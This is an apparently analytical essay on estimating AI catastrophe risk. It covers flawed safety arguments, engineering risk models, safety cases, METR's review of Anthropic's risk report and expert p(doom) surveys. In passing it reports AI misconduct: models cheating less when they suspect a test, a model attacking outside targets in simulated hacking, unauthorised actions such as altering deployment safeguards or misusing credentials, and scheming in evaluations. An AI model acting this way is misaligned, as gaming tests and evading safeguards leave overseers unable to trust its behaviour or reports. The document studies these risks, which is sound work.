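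To find out how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, someone has to vary that belief. In a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, whereas for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one contrived task, but the drop is large. Anthropic's own audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to some choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of which way those choices went or by how much.

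Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulated hacking exercises, and that it often considered whether the environment was fake. If the model attacked only because it had correctly recognized a simulation, the test would exaggerate the danger. Developers can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction. They also can't just discard the tests in which a model mentions being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo had warned, about an earlier OpenAI model, that fewer such mentions could mean the model's awareness had only become harder to see.

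### The chance that the argument is wrong

When the record is too short, people who want to claim a very low risk have to argue for it from theory. But the argument could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to the final number. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

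A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. In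 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because of a calculation error, a mix-up between imperial and metric units.

Extra uncertainty can lower a middling probability estimate as easily as raise it. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any doubt pushes it up. For the same reason, the correction hardly affects large estimates, and might move 10% to 10.001%. It therefore matters a great deal to a developer who claims to have made the risk from AI negligible, but little to someone who already puts that risk at several per cent.

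Ord and colleagues' argument could also be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is and that the report's figure should be taken at face value, the weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure. A more serious difficulty is that the formula doesn't show how to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Most things defended by flawed safety arguments are probably safe anyway. If P(X|not A) were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion.

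### Colliders and the first atomic test

Ord and colleagues used particle accelerators as their main case. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, often at higher energies, without destroying it. This argument applies the same reasoning as the rule of three, with collisions as the trials and an enormous n.

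But cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon are not quite like collisions in an accelerator. A strangelet that a cosmic ray knocked out of the Moon would be moving fast and might pass through harmlessly, whereas one from a head-on collision in an accelerator could be slow enough to react. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues addressed this difference by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any dangerous products would slow down, end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often such products can form. They put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

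The argument took about 30 steps to reach its estimate. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, an even lower limit than the one from 1999.

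People worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that any such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced dangerous ones that got stuck in the Earth. If that argument failed too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail, which is a good way to reduce P(not A). The physicists published no probability. Mangano did mention a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that.

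Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) killing everyone would have to be for it to be acceptable. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure and called for further analysis. CERN went ahead and no disaster followed, as almost everyone on both sides would have predicted.

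The Manhattan Project supposedly had a limit of this kind. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Chicago laboratory, and wrote in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. No known wartime document contains the figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later denied that it was a matter of probabilities and said that ignition was impossible.

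The story is a poor source for what the physicists believed, but the number is still a useful illustration. Supporting a limit of three in a million from experience would take a million harmless explosions. If the calculation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw meant a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times the supposed limit. Physicists at Los Alamos did make a serious error about a bomb in 1954. They overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 and expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

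### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies to any record that only survivors can read. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have eliminated them. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant impact that life has a one in ten chance of surviving. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 500 had no impact and 50 had one. Their geologists would find impacts on only 9% of planets, although the true rate was 50%. If no life ever survived an impact, the remaining geologists would find no impacts, however high the risk.

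In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that our inability to observe our own extinction biases risk estimates from the historical record. His basic objection is that survival is itself evidence of safety. A prisoner who is unhurt after a firing squad shoots could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Or suppose that 1,000 planets are safe and another 1,000 each have a 90% chance of extinction. About 100 of the risky planets will still have inhabitants afterwards, along with all 1,000 safe ones. Survivors who don't know which kind they live on should therefore be 91% confident that theirs is safe. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer with no correction for survivorship.

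That reply is convincing when safe and dangerous planets exist side by side. It is more contested when the danger comes from the laws of nature, which are the same everywhere. In a large enough universe, somebody survives whether those laws are safe or dangerous, and philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is then evidence for the safer laws. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If the universe destroyed planets often, most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which is evidence against frequent destruction.

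The dispute over the shadow matters less for AI than for asteroids or physics. If the shadow is real, a clean record is no evidence about the risk of extinction. If it isn't, the rule of three applies, and a few years of releases still can't rule out a risk of several per cent. The shadow doesn't affect accidents that leave survivors, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against the smaller, more common disasters it predicts. AI developers have begun to collect that sort of data. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times for serious unauthorised actions, such as changing a deployment safeguard or using a credential without permission. Estimating the odds of a catastrophe from that count would require something like the event trees that reactor engineers used to trace how a stuck valve could lead to a melted core.

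## Can engineering risk assessment be adapted to AI systems?

Reactor engineers could draw event trees because a reactor consists of parts, and other industries had recorded how often such parts fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can yet divide a neural network into components and look up a failure rate for each. They also expect advanced systems to fail in ways that no diagram includes, and they compare the assessor's job to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

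Recent proposals therefore treat the AI system as a single part and build the tree from events in the world: someone tries to use the system for harm, the system helps enough to matter, and the defenders fail to notice. The proposals differ in how they identify these pathways and what kind of number they assign to them.

### Hazards by aspect, estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues start from a list of the system's "aspects" instead of a list of disasters, and sort them into four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, the tools and access a system has) and impact domains (the areas of life it could harm). For each aspect, the assessor asks what could go wrong both if the system is good at it and if it is bad at it. A system with extensive knowledge of chemistry might help a poisoner, while one with too little might give a factory a dangerous instruction. The assessor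 then traces pathways forward from the aspects to possible harms, and backward from each harm to the abilities it would require.

Rasmussen's team could never prove that they had found every accident sequence, and this procedure doesn't solve that problem either. It does stop assessors from examining only widely discussed scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving ample room in the estimate for dangers that nobody has thought of.

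Assessors give their estimates as bands, usually a factor of ten wide, and a workbook combines them into a "report card". Suppose an assessor puts the yearly chance of an event between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its death toll between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected toll is then between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year, a hundredfold range. The range widens as the pathway gets longer. If each of five steps has a probability known only to within a factor of ten, the product of those probabilities could vary by a factor of 100,000.

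In practice some of the errors will cancel if they are independent. If every point in a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the possible products fall within about a 130-fold range. But an assessor who underrates AI in general will probably place all five steps too low, so the errors will compound instead of canceling. Bands protect well against false precision at each step, but someone still has to decide how the errors at different steps are related.

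### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to estimate risk in money or lives lost. Jackson and colleagues describe their method as a six-step process. The analyst chooses representative scenarios by type of attacker, target and method, and uses historical data to estimate the harm without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each number in the scenario. The analyst turns their answers into probability distributions, combines them by simulation, and reports the expected yearly damage with a range around it.

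Here is a cyberattack with three stages and invented figures:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading, once in | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of doing damage, once spread | 30% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $6 million | $21.6 million |

In this example, AI adds $15.6 million a year in damage, which analysts call the uplift. The damage rises by a factor of 3.6, the product of 1.5 for more attempts, 1.2 for getting in and 2 for spreading.

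The experts won't be sure that the chance of spreading is 40%, so the analyst replaces that number with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, a and b, give a mean of a/(a + b). With a = 4 and b = 6, the mean is 40%, and 90% of the probability lies between about 17% and 66%. If the experts were more confident, the analyst would use larger values in the same proportion, such as 40 and 60. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random from each curve, calculates the year's damage, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, if the curves are right.

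Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and measured what AI models can do with two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They considered how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the harm done. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study found that AI helped attackers across the types of attack, but for different reasons. In some scenarios AI let attackers do things they couldn't do before, while in others it let them attack more often or brought in people with less skill. A company that wants to reduce the danger needs to know which of these is happening, because limiting the number of requests per user does little to stop an attacker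 who needs only one good answer.

The weakest step is probably converting a test score into a probability. Cybench measures whether a model can solve a set of puzzles, but nobody has measured how often criminals with such a model get into real companies, so experts estimate this by judgment. Good experts are scarce because they must know both the field of attack and the current state of AI, and Murray, Barrett and their co-authors have experimented with language models acting as experts. Jackson and colleagues consider some early results promising but see a danger of circularity when AI systems estimate the risk from AI systems, particularly if those systems begin to detect what the questions are for.

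### Networks that update

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by a different team that also included Jackson, uses a Bayesian network instead of following individual attacks step by step. The network estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a threshold that matters to a government or company. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes.

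Suppose that analysts see a 40% chance that a new model is capable enough to make a billion-dollar attack more likely, and a 50% chance that defences are weak. They put the chance of such an attack this year at 20% if the model is capable and defences are weak, 5% if the model is capable but defences are strong, and 1% if the model isn't capable. The chance given a capable model is the average of 20% and 5%, or 12.5%, so the overall chance is 0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 5.6%. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models would pass, but only 20% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is capable rises to 75%, and the chance of an attack rises to 9.6%. If the company could guarantee strong defences, the chance of an attack would fall to 4%.

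A government could attach a rule to this number, such as a compulsory audit above 8%. The diagram also shows which belief the evidence changed and why, so a critic can challenge the 90% or the 20% directly. But the tables grow quickly, and a node with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations to fill in. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

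### What the workshop could not solve

Eleven people wrote the workshop paper, and several of them had built the methods it compares. They had reason to present those methods favorably, which makes their list of unsolved problems more persuasive.

Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to rise together, and a system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the next. This correlation can have a large effect. For example, an AI system might give an attacker either a 20% or an 80% chance of success at each of five steps, with equal probability. If the steps are independent, the average chance of succeeding at all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If the system is either good at all five or bad at all five, the average is (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵)/2, or 16.4%, about five times higher.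 This is similar to common-cause failure in reactors, except that here the shared cause helps the attacker.

Estimating the correlations between parameters, instead of assuming there are none, would take ten estimates for five parameters and 45 for ten, and nobody has data on most of them. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra numbers could defeat the purpose of adding them. The workshop participants doubted for similar reasons that more detailed models would be better, since detail may only make a guess look accurate.

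The scenarios also cover only part of the danger, so participants suggested that many current methods give something like a lower bound on the risk. If the limit is 1% and the scenarios already add up to 2%, the system is over the limit. If they add up to 0.5%, the missing scenarios could still bring the total above 1%. A lower bound therefore can't establish that a system is under the limit, which is what companies and regulators mostly want to know.

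The deepest problem is that a model of AI catastrophe can't be validated the way an insurer checks a flood model against floods, and its purpose is to help people avoid the event that would test it. The workshop proposed two partial remedies. Analysts can vary each input to see how much the answer changes. This shows which guesses matter, but not whether they are right. Analysts can also test parts of a model by experiment. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a hacking task. If the result is far from the experts' estimate, the analyst knows that this one input is wrong.

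Jackson and colleagues also recommend using several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. If the models give similar results, confidence should increase, and if the results differ, the analyst learns which assumption matters most. This seems right as long as the models really are different. Two models that use the same benchmark and leave out the same scenarios will give similar results for reasons that have little to do with the size of the risk.

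### Why loss of control is harder

Loss of control has no historical baseline, and Jackson and colleagues know of no catalogue for it equivalent to MITRE ATT&CK, which draws on years of defenders' records of what intruders do. There is no such catalogue for chemical or biological weapons either, so the methods suit cyberattacks much better than misuse as a whole.

Uplift studies let researchers test risk models of misuse on people. To test a risk model of loss of control, they have to experiment on the AI system itself, which may detect the test and behave differently.

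Choosing representative scenarios is also riskier when the adversary is searching for a way through. If an AI system has 50 separate ways round its safeguards, each with a 1% chance of working, an analyst who models one in detail will report a 1% risk. But a system that could try all 50 without being stopped would succeed about 39% of the time. Human attackers search for weak points too, but they leave a record of the routes they have used, which defenders can use to decide where to look.

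An analyst could still write down a pathway to loss of control and assign a probability to each step. But almost every probability would be an expert's opinion about something nobody has observed, and the steps would be strongly correlated because a single system would carry out all of them. The range on the final estimate might be so wide that it excluded very little.

### Safety cases

AI developers have mostly turned to safety cases, which don't require a total. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the narrower claims that support it below, and test results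 or other evidence at the bottom. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation.

Interest in safety cases grew quickly among AI researchers from 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think the AI researchers adopted the term but left out much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when design begins and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found no serious problems. Aircraft makers test engines by firing birds into them, but passengers are safe mainly because of decisions the makers made long before that test.

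Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. They also found a published template that attached evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. A critic most needs to see that argument, because a model's failure on a set of hacking tests supports the claim only if the tests were hard enough and the model was trying to pass them.

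In their own example, the top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe. They divide this into two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they call for evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment. During development, for instance, a company can remove dangerous material from the training data, which helps whether or not the finished model behaves well in tests.

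This is an improvement, but it still depends on tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) in test scenarios from over 10% to under 1%. They treat the remainder as a residual risk that the developer may choose to accept. But if the training partly taught the model to recognise such scenarios, the rate elsewhere could have fallen by much less, and the developer would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

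The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected throughout development. That is a fair defence of the method, but Greenblatt's objection is about how AI companies are likely to use it. A company that has to argue for a conclusion has an incentive to look for support for it, as NASA officials did when they claimed that a damaged O-ring had a safety factor of three.

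### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has come closest to trying this in public. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be very low, though "not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had also discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

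Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight claims, graded in words instead of numbers. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four grounds for the second claim, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests, but rates the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each. Together, the four can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. A model that behaved well whenever it thought someone was watching might weaken several of them at once. Anthropic lists such evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument, along with hidden abilities and sudden changes as models grow.

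METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its review of this argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

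That last doubt matters more than the agreement, because if Anthropic would probably have reported a low risk whether the risk was low or high, its report is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if the conclusion is correct.

The grounds for the agreement also won't hold for long. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is misaligned enough to try, and gets past the safeguards. With invented chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, the total is 1 in 20,000. That total is low almost entirely because the model is unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe. If a later model certainly can, and the other chances stay the same, the total becomes 1 in 20. Abilities are rising fast. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) described agents that could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks.

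Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

METR got much more access for a later assessment of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in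 October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who had seen all the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was premature to talk of auditing AI companies. She wrote that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can judge it. The Rasmussen report supports her view. Lewis's reviewers could find its mistakes because the government had published the working, down to the formula for relief valves.

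### Is a model useful before its total is?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model is worth building even before reliable numbers are available, because the work exposes hidden assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps an attack depends on. They add that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, much as the Rasmussen report's comparisons stayed useful after its total risk estimate lost credibility.

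In the cyberattack in the table, a defence that brought the chance of spreading back to 20% would cut the damage from $21.6 million to $10.8 million. One that brought the number of attempts back to 200 would cut it to $14.4 million. The first defence would still be better if each attack cost ten times as much, but perhaps not if attackers had another route that didn't require spreading.

An untrustworthy estimate of total risk is therefore often good enough for choosing between safeguards. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a model at all, because that requires knowing whether the risk is below some limit. The ranking of safeguards can be correct whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten. Once the estimate is published, people may also quote it without its caveats, as they did with the meteorite comparison.

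METR's finding about limited abilities is useful even without an estimate of total risk, because it identifies the assumption that most of the argument depends on, and therefore the one to watch. The workshop participants thought that analysts should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, for instance when a company produces a much more capable system, and not only on a fixed schedule. For Anthropic, that would mean reassessing the assumption about limited abilities with each large jump in ability, even if the next scheduled report is months away.

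## What are expert probabilities of AI catastrophe worth?

Anthropic grades the risk from its models in words, but some of its researchers give numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Such a figure is known as a p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that week, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. In October, Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody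 really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Surveys and forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on such remarks by asking many people the same defined question. Their results differ enormously, partly because different surveys and tournaments ask different questions.

| When | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
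| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | Sceptics about AI risk | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2023 | People concerned about AI risk | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Late 2025 | AI risk specialists | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% |
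| Mid-2026 | Experts on AI and its effects | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 2025 figure is a mean and the others are medians.

### What the forecasters did

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October that year, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or below.

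The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller study in which 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading and talking online and by video call. The sceptics' median probability of AI catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The initial 250-fold difference doesn't measure how far experts in general differ, because the institute picked these people for their disagreement. But each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

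Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. The concerned group, whose median date was 2045, started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and whether anyone would survive.

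More recent studies have mostly covered smaller disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 for the MIT FutureTech study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective precautions, five were still above 10%.

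Those results sound much worse than the 2022 ones, but they use a broader definition of catastrophe, which would include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. In tournaments that set the bar at about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The results are also means, which one very high answer can raise. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Their introduction also attributes an estimate of about a 3% chance of extinction to the 2022 tournament's forecasters, but that was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

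The most useful recent figures come from a panel that regularly answers new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's round of May and June 2026. The median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity rose from 2% to 10% when the question assumed rapid AI progress, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A large part of a p(doom) may therefore be a forecast of AI progress, which we can check sooner than a forecast of catastrophe. Superforecasters evidently don't dismiss harm from AI in general, since they gave a 70% chance of a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave it 62%.

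### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by counting similar past events, deducing it from a theory, or relying on personal judgment. They think all three methods fail for AI extinction risk, and that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject.

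Estimating a probability by counting past events requires a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can use the records of other drivers. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

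A theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size. They can extrapolate because the same physics applies at every size. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives an example of extrapolating without such a theory. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending that curve to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times lower. Estimates of AI catastrophe have even less support, because there is no such curve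 to extend.

That leaves judgment, which Knight thought people could check against a person's record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that no record can show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

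The numbers are that large because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree about, and because Narayanan and Kapoor have them answer different questions. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. By the rule of three, accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time, so it is evidence that the forecasts are too high. We can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks, at least where we can check many forecasts of rare events. But I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody knows whether someone who forecasts those events well can also forecast AI extinction well.

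When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. For one of these, AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so someone looking for the most reliable p(doom) can't simply pick the forecaster with the best score.

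### False precision

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the blogger Jake Gold (2026) complained after Hubinger's post that most people take such a figure from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting AI extinction. "Above 10%" is not very exact, so the tournament's 0.38% is a clearer case of false precision. Its second digit is meaningless when a quarter of the superforecasters were above 1% and another quarter were close to zero.

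People's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. As titotal reports, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect. Specialists who have thought about AI for years may also give more consistent answers than the public. Still, someone with a definite belief about a probability shouldn't change it by a factor of 600,000 when asked to write it in a different format.

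Asking for percentages may push estimates up, because people rarely give answers below 1%. Modesty can also push them up. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because it would seem arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Other habits push estimates down, such as assuming the future will resemble the present.

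Officials have to interpret experts' probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In their view, experts express vague fears as numbers, which officials then translate back into vague feelings.

### Does refusing a number help?

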